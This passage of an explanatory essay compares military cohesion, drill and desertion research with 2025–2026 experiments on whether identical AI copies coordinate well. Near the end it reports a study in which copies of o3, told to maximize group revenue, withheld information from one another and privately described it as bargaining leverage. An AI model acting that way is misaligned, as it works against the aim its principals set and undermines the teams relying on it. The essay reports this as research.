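Each F-15 pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters. One later estimated that he had seen them for three or four seconds, the other for two or three. Their training pictures showed Black Hawks from the ground and without extra fuel tanks. These two carried such tanks on stub wings, which made them look like the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters,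 but the lead pilot took it as agreement. Each pilot fired one missile.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour who had survived friendly fire, studied how so many safeguards had failed together. He attributed this to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and the adjustments clash when the groups suddenly depend on one another.

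Most of the adjustments were reasonable when people made them. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, which nobody had told the F-15 pilots about. Controllers normally handed an aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone, but they did not do this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border briefly and would soon have had to be handed back. Even keeping the Black Hawks on the outside frequency had been presented to the task force commander as a safety measure, because their radios were older.

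These habits did no harm as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April they flew far into the zone, and their safety depended on three groups with different ideas of normal practice. Even two crews identical in training and character could have developed different habits after years of different work, and so could copies of an AI model with different histories.

Drift is also hard for a commander to notice. The task force commander flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had made an effort to get the Black Hawks' schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low. The commander saw the schedule at the squadron's briefings and, according to Leveson and colleagues, assumed every squadron received it. The F-15s did not fly such low missions, and their leader had not asked for the schedule.

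### Drift or indiscipline

Snook concluded that the people involved had behaved much as theory would predict. This is hard to accept about an instructor who was asleep, or a wingman who fired at a helicopter he had not identified. An Air Force task force concluded that two failures of individual performance had contributed to the shootdown. The AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target. The task force found no sign of a larger problem in the Air Force.

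GAO gives evidence that the pilots' conduct was more than drift. The Airspace Control Order required them to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who represented headquarters and could stop an attack. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's orders to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then told the F-15s' representative at a meeting that the officer's word was final. Because a senior officer had just restated the rule, it had not been slowly forgotten, although GAO could not confirm that either pilot attended the meeting.

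The pilots also had no need to hurry. Officials told GAO that the slow helicopters threatened nobody, and that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass." The task force commander suspected rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous kill and were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later.

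Individual error explains why the pilots fired. If either had looked properly, the helicopters would probably have survived the confusion over codes and frequencies. But individual error does not explain why an AWACS crew that knew about the helicopters never mentioned them. The accident board's legal adviser also said that reporting to the headquarters officer "may not have been common practice", which suggests that some pilots had drifted away from even this rule. The Air Force acted as if the trouble went beyond a few people. One of its teams made about 140 recommendations, covering training, radar control and identification.

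Leveson and colleagues put more of the responsibility on commanders. They cite testimony that Black Hawk pilots had complained six months before the shootdown about fighters locking radar onto their helicopters, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. Nothing changed until after the shootdown. They also reject Snook's claim that a broken computer terminal kept two controllers from talking as they normally would. The controllers did not usually hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

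Their analysis also shows that some of what happened was not quite drift, because no written procedure had ever covered how the AWACS should hand over helicopters in the zone. When the task force reorganized in 1991, it abolished the post responsible for coordinating the Army helicopters with the Air Force but did not update its plan. In these respects the case, despite its two volumes of rules, resembles the rescue mission.

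Snook's theory remains the best explanation of how competent groups could each think their own practice was normal. But it is an after-the-fact explanation of a single disaster. The same habits had continued through thousands of safe flights, and a study of one accident cannot show how much they raised the risk.

A missing procedure can also affect behaviour differently from one that people have stopped following. The pilots at Desert One knew they were dealing with strangers, so they stopped to ask who was giving the orders. The F-15 pilots believed they knew the rules and that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, so a brief look seemed sufficient.

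Commanders began making changes the day after the shootdown. They put helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. They also required every aircraft to confirm by voice, before entering the zone, that its secure identification code was working, so that crews would learn of a failure before they flew in.

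## Testing whether soldiers who are alike fight better

So much went wrong at once in both Iran and Iraq that nobody can say how much a common procedure helped. Researchers looking for a more general answer have compared hundreds of companies, and hundreds of armies, whose soldiers were alike to different degrees. They have mostly studied a kind of sameness that drillmasters cared little about: whether the men came from the same place, had done the same work before the war, or liked one another. A few psychologists have tested the effect of moving in step, mostly on students.

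### Union companies and Carolina companies

Costa and Kahn (2001), in *Cowards and Heroes*, tried to explain why over 90% of Union Army soldiers did not desert during the American Civil War (1861 to 1865). A soldier who thought only of himself would have deserted. Pay was low and came late, and more than one in five of the white men who fought in the war died. The army caught only about 40% of deserters and executed hardly any of them.

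They describe these soldiers' work as largely learning to move in lines, obey without hesitation and master the nine steps of loading a musket. One man's skills were therefore a perfect substitute for another's, though the men differed in whether they stayed.

Costa and Kahn used the records of 303 companies, each of about 100 men. They counted the days until a soldier deserted, went absent without leave or was arrested, and accounted for men who died before any of these happened. To measure how mixed a company was, they squared each group's share of the men and subtracted the sum of the squares from 1. The result is the chance that two men picked at random belong to different groups. It is 0 if every man was born in the same place, 0.5 if half were born in Ireland and half in Germany, and 0.75 if there were four equal groups.

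Costa and Kahn found that men were less likely to desert or otherwise shirk if their company was more alike in ethnicity, occupation and age, and that the makeup of the company mattered more than ideology or morale. They published the finding in a journal in 2003 and extended it in their book *Heroes and Cowards* (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war* gives the book's estimate that group loyalty was twice as important as ideology in preventing desertion. But the two economists had no direct measure of loyalty and inferred it from how alike the men were. Their measures of ideology were also rough, such as the year a man enlisted and his county's vote for Lincoln.

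Similar men may have stayed partly because they came from the same towns, and their neighbours would hear if they ran. Soldiers' letters were not censored and often reported on comrades, so Union companies had the kind of local ties that Prussian regiments had drawn on. The American Prospect (2009) reports the book's finding that the odds of a deserter moving away after returning home nearly tripled if he came from a region that supported Lincoln in 1864.

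The main weakness is that nobody assigned these men to companies at random. Cities probably raised more mixed companies than villages did, and city recruits may have differed in ways the records do not show, although Costa and Kahn allowed for the size of the place where a man enlisted. The American Prospect also faults the book for passing over tactics and unit pride. Standing shoulder to shoulder in long lines did much to keep men together, as the magazine points out, but companies of every makeup stood in such lines, so the lines do not easily explain why the mixed companies lost more men.

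In a separate study of more than 5,000 black Union soldiers, Costa and Kahn found that companies combining freed slaves with men born free had more desertion than companies made up mostly of one group. But the former slaves in the mixed companies learned from the free men and were better off for it after the war.

Captains were much less interchangeable than privates. In *Frontline Leadership* (2025), Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich followed 2.2 million Union soldiers week by week. They rated each captain by how few men deserted from his company in quiet weeks, after adjusting for the company's characteristics. In the 19 largest land battles, desertions over the day of battle and the next two days rose by 2.5% under captains with above-median ratings and by 4.3% under the others. Because the ratings could partly reflect the company rather than its captain, they also examined companies whose captain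 died in battle and was replaced. A better successor reduced desertions in the next battle by about 7%.

The army had no obvious way to pick good captains. Wealth, occupation, age and literacy before the war did not predict how good a captain would be, and the army was no more likely to promote the better ones. Captains improved modestly with practice, mostly in their first few months. Companies under better captains also had more men killed in battle, so a low desertion rate does not show that soldiers were safer or fought more skilfully.

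Peter Bearman's *Desertion as Localism* (1991) examined a little over 3,000 enlisted Confederate soldiers from North Carolina. It found that units of similar men deserted less than mixed ones at the start of the war but more by its end. Bearman argued that men who served beside their neighbours came to feel loyal to their own community rather than to the South, and deserted when the two loyalties conflicted.

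His evidence comes from one state, which had the highest desertion rate in the Confederacy, so the same reversal may not have happened elsewhere. The records are also patchy, and estimates of the state's total desertions range from about 14,000 to 23,000.

### Holding out together and leaving together

Both findings can be true if similarity strengthens whatever the group is inclined to do. Costa and Kahn wrote in a summary for The Volokh Conspiracy that desertion from the Union Army fell when it was winning battles. The army won more of them as the war went on. By 1865 the Confederacy was plainly losing, its soldiers' families were in hardship, and many of their homes lay behind Union lines. *It is no longer a reproach to be known as a deserter*, a post on the same blog as *At the end of the day, everyone was a Ranger* (2015), reports that groups of hometown friends who had fought together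 in 1861 often deserted together in 1865.

*Interdependent Hitting Times* (Abbring and Yu, 2026) shows mathematically how this could happen. Its main example is a declining shopping mall with two large stores, each of which earns more while the other stays open. If the stores are very different, they close one after the other, but if they are similar enough, the first closure makes the other store close immediately.

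The same reasoning works for two soldiers. Suppose hardship runs from 0 to 100, and each man has a breaking point that is lower when he is alone than when his comrade is with him. In an unlike pair, the weaker man leaves at 50, or at 40 if alone, and the stronger man leaves at 80, or at 70 if alone. In an alike pair, each man leaves at 65, or at 55 if alone. The average breaking points are the same in both pairs.

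| Hardship has reached | Deserters in the unlike pair | Deserters in the alike pair |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 67 | 1 | 2 |
| 75 | 2 | 2 |

At 60, the alike pair is doing better, as Costa and Kahn would expect. At 67, it has lost both men while the unlike pair still has one, as in Bearman's companies late in the war. The table assumes that the men in the alike pair trust each other to hold out as long as possible. If each expects the other to leave sooner, they can leave together at any point from 55 to 65, even though they are perfectly similar.

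It is hard to show that real soldiers influenced each other in this way. Two men who desert on the same night may simply have suffered under the same artillery fire. Costa and Kahn tried to account for such contagion by including in their calculations the share of a company that had deserted, but de Paula (2008), in *Inference in a Synchronization Game with Social Interactions*, points out that this cannot separate influence from a common cause. His own test assumes that hardship builds up smoothly, so that men who ignored one another would almost never reach their breaking points at the same moment. He applied it to Union soldiers and found evidence that they influenced each other. However, a sudden disaster could make that assumption false, and Abbring and Yu have since identified a gap in his account of what each man would expect the others to do.

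Comrades could even change which side a man was on. *Peer Influence on West Point Cadets' Civil War Allegiances* (Guo, Jackson and Jia, 2025) studies men who had trained at the US military academy and then had to choose an army. The share of a man's classmates who came from free states varied almost by chance, and the higher it was, the more likely he was to join the Union Army, even if he came from a slave state. The influence was stronger among men who had also served together in the Mexican-American War. Unlike Bearman's soldiers, who gave up the army for their neighbours, some of these officers put their comrades ahead of their home states.

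### Inequality in armies

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) compares whole armies by how unequally the state treats their ethnic groups, though it is easy to misread as a study of diversity. Lyall gives each ethnic group in an army a score of 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it uses violence against them. He multiplies each score by the group's share of the soldiers and adds up the results. The total is called the "Military Inequality Coefficient" (Wavell Room, 2021).

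On Lyall's measure, an army of ten peoples with equal rights would score 0, while an army drawn entirely from one people whom the ruler had massacred would score 1, even though its soldiers would be more alike. Lyall is therefore testing the effect of how a state treats its soldiers' communities before a war, and his results do not show that difference itself is harmful. He has also written of "the war-fighting advantages of diversity".

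His data took seven years to build. NDU Press reports that 134 coders working in 21 languages produced 825 observations of states and other forces at war between 1800 and 2011. According to PRIO, a war had to include direct battle and at least 500 battle deaths to qualify. The more unequal an army was, the more its soldiers deserted or changed sides, the more casualties it suffered, and the more often it used force to make its own men fight.

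Lyall thinks this happens because mistreated soldiers have less reason to fight for the state and because their commanders do not trust them. The ISSF roundtable adds that commanders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty organize their forces in ways that make them less effective. In EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, Lyall gives the example of the Mahdist state in Sudan. Its ruler, the Khalifa, had repressed the groups that supplied nearly two-thirds of his soldiers. When the British invaded in 1896, many of his men deserted or defected, and he resorted to killing his own soldiers to make the rest fight.

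The British also had machine guns and modern artillery, which would have inflicted heavy losses even on a perfectly equal army. Lyall tries to deal with such problems by combining his statistics with paired case studies. According to Lawfare, he tests three rival explanations, including whether an army relies on volunteers or conscripts, and none of them is sufficient. But governments that abuse minorities often govern badly in other ways, and statistics can adjust only for those that somebody recorded. The coders also had to judge how states treated particular groups as far back as 1800.

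Wavell Room describes Lyall's book as an argument against the claim that drill and discipline make a force work smoothly. That goes a little too far, because Lyall did not compare armies that drilled more with armies that drilled less. His results suggest that training cannot make up for everything a state has done to its soldiers' families, but they don't show how much it can do.

### Liking each other and sharing an aim

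Researchers usually distinguish social cohesion, how much a group's members like one another, from task cohesion, their commitment to a shared aim. The distinction became politically important in the United States because opponents of admitting gay soldiers, and of letting women into combat units, argued that soldiers who did not bond would fight badly. That argument is much weaker if only task cohesion affects how well soldiers fight.

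Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper made the best-known comparison in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (1994). They combined 49 studies, with about 8,700 participants, from laboratories, workplaces, sport and the military. More cohesive groups performed better, but the average correlation was about 0.25, so cohesion accounted for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in performance. Mullen and Copper traced the link mainly to commitment to the task, and found little sign that members' liking for one another contributed. They also found that success increased cohesion more than cohesion increased success.

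A 1999 meta-analysis of military studies by Laurel Oliver and colleagues found a stronger link, a correlation of about 0.4 between cohesion and group performance. The correlation with individual soldiers' performance was about half as strong. But most of the performance measures were ratings and results from peacetime training, and the analysis did not settle which kind of cohesion was responsible.

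Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin relied on this research in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (2006), a reply to Leonard Wong and colleagues. Wong's team had interviewed American soldiers after the 2003 invasion of Iraq and concluded that they fought above all for one another. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin objected that soldiers' own explanations are weak evidence of what made them fight, and that Wong's team had not compared closer units with less close ones. They concluded that soldiers need to share a commitment to the mission but do not need to like one another. Wong replied that trust between soldiers in combat is deeper than the friendliness that laboratory studies measure.

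MacCoun and his co-authors were right about the interviews, but they dismissed social cohesion too firmly. In 2003 Daniel Beal and colleagues had reanalysed the research with newer methods and found that liking one another, commitment to the task and pride in the group were each separately linked to performance. The link was stronger when researchers measured members' behaviour rather than results, and when the work required members to depend closely on each other, as it does in a rifle platoon. None of these analyses does much to establish cause and effect. Even COHORT, which changed how closely soldiers knew each other, never produced a usable comparison of how well they fought.

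*At the end of the day, everyone was a Ranger* suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. In earlier research on the Spanish Civil War, its author found that social similarity did more to prevent desertion in units of volunteers than in units of conscripts. Similarity apparently helps people who are willing to fight but unsure of one another. It cannot hold a unit together when its members do not want to be there, and it may not matter among people who have already proved their commitment.

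The post's example of proven commitment is the US Army's Ranger School, a brutal course in leading small units, from which the first two women graduated in 2015. A classmate who had carried the squad's automatic weapon for three days asked for someone to take it, and everyone refused except Kristen Griest, one of the two women, who was as exhausted as he was. Several men said that they had doubted the women at first, but that it soon stopped mattering to them whether a soldier was a man or a woman. These men had completed the course themselves and were speaking to reporters at its end, so their accounts illustrate the idea but hardly test it.

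### Moving in time

None of these studies tests drill, which might create a bond among men who have nothing in common. The historian William McNeill proposed this in *Keeping Together in Time* (1995). As a recruit in Texas in 1941, he was in a unit that had so little equipment that it marched to fill the time. He expected to find this absurd but remembered enjoying it, and described "a strange sense of personal enlargement". He called the effect muscular bonding. He thought dancing had produced it in early communities, and that Maurice of Nassau rediscovered it by accident when he made soldiers drill every day. In McNeill's account, drill gave poor men from anywhere a new community, and they obeyed and stood their ground because they felt they belonged to it.

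McNeill's theory would explain why armies kept close-order drill long after soldiers stopped fighting in lines. But he based it on his own memory and on historical cases in which drilled armies also had better pay, better officers and harsher punishments.

Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath tested part of the idea in *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009). In their first experiment, 30 students walked around a campus in groups of three, either in step or normally. They then played a game in which each member of a group secretly chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more if the group's lowest number was high, but anyone who chose a number above the lowest lost money. It therefore made sense to choose a high number only if you trusted the other two to do the same. A rank of musketeers is similar, because it has to wait for its slowest man. Students who had walked in step chose higher numbers.

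In the second experiment, 96 people listened to the Canadian national anthem through headphones. Some sang along, some also moved plastic cups in time with it, and some heard it at different speeds so that their movements did not match. Those who had acted in sync again did better in the game. The third experiment, with 105 people, used a game in which each player could keep tokens or put them into a common pool, and the synchronized groups contributed more. The effect did not depend on participants feeling happier, which fits poorly with the elation McNeill remembered. The samples were small, and the walking experiment had only ten groups.

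Later experiments came somewhat closer to drill. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2018) had groups of strangers march around a sports stadium, in or out of step, at a brisk or gentle pace. Marching in step made people cooperate more in a later task only if the marching had been strenuous. Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook (2014) found that men who had just walked in step with another man judged an angry-looking criminal in a photograph to be smaller and less muscular. That effect could make soldiers braver or overconfident. In another of Wiltermuth's experiments, people who had walked in step with someone were more willing to put live insects into what they thought was a killing machine when that person asked them to. Synchrony apparently does not make people more careful about what they go along with, and neither did the ties among Bearman's soldiers.

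Two meta-analyses supported the general effect. Miriam Rennung and Anja Göritz (2016) combined 60 experiments and found a medium-sized increase in friendly attitudes and helpful behaviour. Reneeta Mogan and colleagues (2017) combined 42 studies with more than 4,000 participants and also found positive effects on cooperation and on how close people felt. These experiments measure how people divide money, whether they help a stranger or how much they say they like one another, usually a few minutes after a short exercise. None measures friction in combat, or even whether a group that has marched together carries out a plan with fewer delays. They also provide little evidence about months of drill under a sergeant, which could have a much stronger effect or no lasting effect.

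Doubts about the basic finding have grown. Rennung and Göritz had already noticed that the effect's size depended partly on the experimenters, who often knew which groups were supposed to cooperate more. In 2022 Shaina Atwood, Adena Schachner and Samuel Mehr reported that most published studies had not properly guarded against this, and that several attempts to repeat the results with better controls had failed. They then described the experiments to new participants and asked them to predict how synchrony would affect people. None of these participants had moved in time with anyone, but their predictions closely matched the published results, including findings of no effect.

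## Identical AI copies: the claim and the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Unlike drilled soldiers, copies of an AI model start out identical. They run the same program with the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Two copies can still act differently if they receive different inputs, build up different histories or make different random choices while generating text. Experiments on copies can therefore come closer than any study of regiments to isolating the effects of sameness.

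### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's essay concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, not the models of 2025. A firm with one AI engineer of this kind could run a million copies, each with the original's skill, judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that already worked well together. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, read every proposed change to the code and answer every customer. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting on another's behalf serves his own interests instead. Patel argues that this problem would vanish inside such a firm, because every worker would want the same thing and know what mattered most.

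His promise of "approximately no miscommunication" depends on more than the copies being identical. He makes it in a passage about a central model that keeps sending out copies and then absorbs what they have learned, from summaries or even through changes to its weights. The models would also exchange latent representations, the numbers a model works with internally, instead of putting everything into words. Many of the copies would be specialists, so they would not be identical.

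Patel was only 25% sure of this picture. He also expected one agency problem to get worse, because the AI workers would know everything about the firm while its outside shareholders would know as little as they do now. In a note, he wondered whether firms would want models to keep communicating in separate symbols after all, since having to compress a thought can improve it.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 test only part of Patel's claim. Their copies sent each other text or nothing, and nobody merged them afterwards. If such copies fail to coordinate, Patel could answer that they lacked the channel he had in mind. But developers already run teams of such copies, and the teams' failures show which problems that channel and merging would have to solve.

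### Two copies and two tasks

Two deterministic copies that receive the same input and cannot communicate will always choose the same task, so they cannot divide two tasks between them. Greater intelligence does not help, because any reason for one copy to take the first task applies equally to the other. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace this result to a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin about identical processors in a network.

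If the two copies each toss a coin instead, they choose different tasks half the time. Larger groups do much worse. Five copies can choose among five tasks in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways, and only 5! = 120 of these give every task exactly one copy, so random choice succeeds about 4% of the time. If all five choose again after every failure, they need 26 attempts on average.

More generally, suppose *N* agents choose independently among *K* tasks, all with the same probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that the chance of their all choosing different tasks is at most

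(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

Spare tasks help, since two agents choosing among eight tasks can pick different ones up to seven times in eight. But their chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 27%. A better model or prompt cannot raise that limit as long as both agents choose with the same probabilities.

Numbering the agents solves the problem. Agent 1 takes task 1 and agent 2 takes task 2, just as Prussian platoons knew from their numbers when to fire. If nobody is there to hand out numbers, the agents can draw them. Patil and colleagues built a neural network in which each agent picks a random number, shows it to the others and acts according to its rank. In the two-task game, its agents succeeded every time, while the deterministic methods stayed near 50%. When the researchers replaced the shared ranking with ordinary random noise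 in a combat game, the team never won. Drawing numbers requires one round of messages, which the copies in the original puzzle did not have.

A label helps a group coordinate only if everyone knows what its holder should do. Platoon numbers worked because every officer also knew the firing sequence. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect coloured balls, and the copies gained nothing when both reached for the same ball. The researchers named one copy Leader and the other Follower. With the randomness turned off, the pair never finished the job, with or without these names. The names didn't help because neither copy could tell from them which balls were the leader's.

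### Matching and differing

Real models usually involve some randomness, so experiments have to show how often copies interfere with each other. The largest test, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ran about 53,000 games with 13 models and told each player only that the others were running the same model. The players chose once, simultaneously and without communicating. The researchers also rotated the names of the actions, so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

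Sinishaw and colleagues scored the results from −1, the worst possible joint outcome, to +1, the best. A score of 0 matched a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Copies generally did well in games that rewarded matching. In anti-coordination games, where players have to choose different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, worse than if they had chosen at random. The researchers conclude that knowing the other player is a copy helps when the two must match but hurts when they must differ.

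This conclusion fits the small models better than the two stronger ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two copies choosing with identical probabilities could hardly have scored so high, so something must have distinguished them, probably that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. If so, the stronger models could use the player numbers alone to divide the roles, without being told the rule.

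The two stronger models did not play the team games, which had four to six players, because it would have cost too much. The eleven open models did poorly in these games, and when the number of actions rose from two to three, nearly all of them fell below the Nash level in most games. The open models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so their results are weak evidence about large teams of capable copies. Newer models have since overtaken the two stronger ones.

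Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast within one task. With some randomness and a plain prompt, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, completed 97% of episodes in which they had to pick the same target, but only 41% of those in which they had to divide the targets. Asking each copy to predict what the other would do raised the success rate for dividing targets to 73%, but lowered the rate for picking the same one to 87%. In one version of the task, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to meet and only about 30% when they had to separate. If one copy goes right because it predicts that the other will go left, the other has probably done the same.

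The researchers then prompted each copy to work out from the scene whether a target needed both copies or only one, and to take the part that matched its role. Success rose to nearly 100% in both settings. The prompt worked rather like a standard operating procedure, since it gave every copy the same method for deciding who did what.

Collisions also occur in practical work. Anthropic describes a project in which several Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent picked a different one to work on. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single large task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

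According to InfoQ (2026), Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, put no agent in charge of the others. He got them working in parallel again by having GCC, an established compiler, compile part of the kernel for each agent, and he gave some agents specialized jobs. For quick checks, the agents ran different random samples of the tests, so that together they covered all of them. The copies became more useful once Carlini made their situations less alike.

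Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied copies that had to adjust to each other over many rounds. Each agent named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 60 and ten copies all say 10, the total is too high. If they all then drop to 3, it is too low, and they can keep overshooting together. With GPT-4.1, each additional member cut a group's odds of success by about 8%, so a group of fifteen had just over a third of the odds of a group of three. Groups did better with more randomness. When Riedl gave the agents different invented personalities and told them to think about what the others might do, they settled into complementary roles. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and larger groups of people also find the game harder.

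### Conventions between copies

People who cannot communicate often make the same choice by picking whatever stands out. If pairs of strangers are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, many people will say 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 questions of this kind that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered.

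The models agreed with each other more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different ones, which supports the idea that similarity helps models match. But more reasoning did not help. One model wrote longer and longer justifications and then often chose the first option on the list. Two copies with that habit will match only if they see the list in the same order. Most of these models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are well out of date.

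In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies can rely on a convention they have never agreed on. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, but nobody has said whether "on" means cat or dog. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees the pair 5 points.

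In Alice's role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical instance of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. It behaved as though it had a settled idea of what the lamp meant, which would have let the two copies use the lamp to earn the full 10 points. But it turned the lamp on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob couldn't tell from the lamp which animal it was. If cats and dogs are equally common and Bob guesses anyway, the pair will average zero.

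Gemini 3 Pro did consistently use "on" to mean cat, and its copies played well together but badly with other models, some of which adopted the opposite convention just as readily. Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also gave every agent the same short text of general principles for working with an unknown partner. Pairs of different models then consistently took the safe 5 points. Shared principles of this kind are close to what armies mean by doctrine, and here they worked between agents that were not copies.

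GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are now out of date. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and got considerably different results. Each model wrote a program to play a cooperative game, rather than choosing moves one at a time, then tested the program by pairing it with a copy of itself and revised it. The researchers then paired programs from independent runs, which had never played together. One game was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen and lose points for serving the wrong dish.

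| Average score over six kitchens | With itself | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The first row shows how badly agents can work together when they share a training method but were trained separately. In self-play training, an agent learns by practising with itself for a very long time. Each run produced habits that worked very well with copies of the same agent but failed with agents from any other run, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Austrian colonels created a similar problem before 1749 by drilling their regiments separately.

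The two newest models lost only about 5% of their score when they were paired with a partner from another run. Their programs also worked with those of other models, so the ability to anticipate an unfamiliar partner apparently mattered more than being a copy. GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts, so it was probably not recalling solutions from its training.

The setup made coordination easier in some ways. The models had advance notice that they must prepare for a stranger, and they had time to test their ideas. The two cooks also had distinct positions, so the models did not have to invent a way to tell them apart. Some gaps in score remained. In one kitchen, GPT-6 Astra scored 214 with itself and 177 with a partner from another run. Even so, Hayler and colleagues' finding that such programs coordinate badly no longer holds for current models.

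Much larger teams also do useful work. Chirra and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents collaborated on OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The result shows that coordination on that scale is possible, but not how much effort the agents wasted.

### Copies against mixed teams

If sameness itself helps, a team of copies should coordinate better than a team of different models of similar ability. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a three-player survival game. The players explore, trade, build and fight, and some tasks require two or three of them to act at the same time or in quick succession.

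The researchers compared six mixed teams with the same models' average score when each played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, which is a large loss because the models averaged only about 7% with their own copies. Five of the six scored higher on ordinary tasks, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points.

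Sameness may not explain all of it. When a task needs every player, the weakest one can hold back the rest, so a mixed team could fall below the average even if its members understood each other perfectly. This may be enough to explain the results of three of the six teams, which did better than their weakest member had done with its own copies. It cannot fully explain the result of a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models, which scored 5.0% even though its weakest member had scored 8.8% with its own copies. When the three swapped roles they scored 8.6%, so a good part of the loss came from how the roles were assigned. Tessera and colleagues call the comparison initial evidence.

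Communication made a bigger difference than being identical. Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5% on coordination in the hardest version of the game, close to the 18.9% that three human players scored in a single session. When the researchers stopped the copies from sending messages, the score fell to 5.3%. The copies still had to tell each other what they had found, who should act and when. The models in this experiment were strong in early 2026 but are no longer current.

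*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 older models on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. It found no special penalty for mixing different models. A mixed pair usually scored between what each model scored when paired with its own copy. Teams of copies also tended to score lower as they grew from two players to five. The best models averaged around 15 out of 25 points, while expert human players score above 20. Because Hanabi limits what players can tell each other and sets the same rules for everyone's hints, different models may have less room to misunderstand one another than in an open-ended game.

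### Copies that bargained with each other

Patel's copies have no reason to work against one another because they share the firm's aims. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the pieces. A copy lost nothing by sharing a piece, and a public directory showed who held what. All ten were told to maximize the revenue of the whole group.

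A simple program that asked for everything it needed and shared everything on request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that total. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% of it, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

The o3 copies reached 95% when the system granted every request automatically, so they understood the tasks well enough. They stayed at 15% when the system made all the requests and left the copies to answer them. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nothing like this.

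The researchers' test is less convincing for o3-mini. It had shared information in response to about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. The number of automatic requests may have confused it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it was unwilling to help.

The o3 copies took the same approach, which was to look after themselves. A copied goal brings agents together if it is "maximize the group's revenue", but can set them against each other if each copy understands it as "complete my own tasks". A small payment for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the optimum. An explicit rule to request, share and submit at once raised output by 83%.

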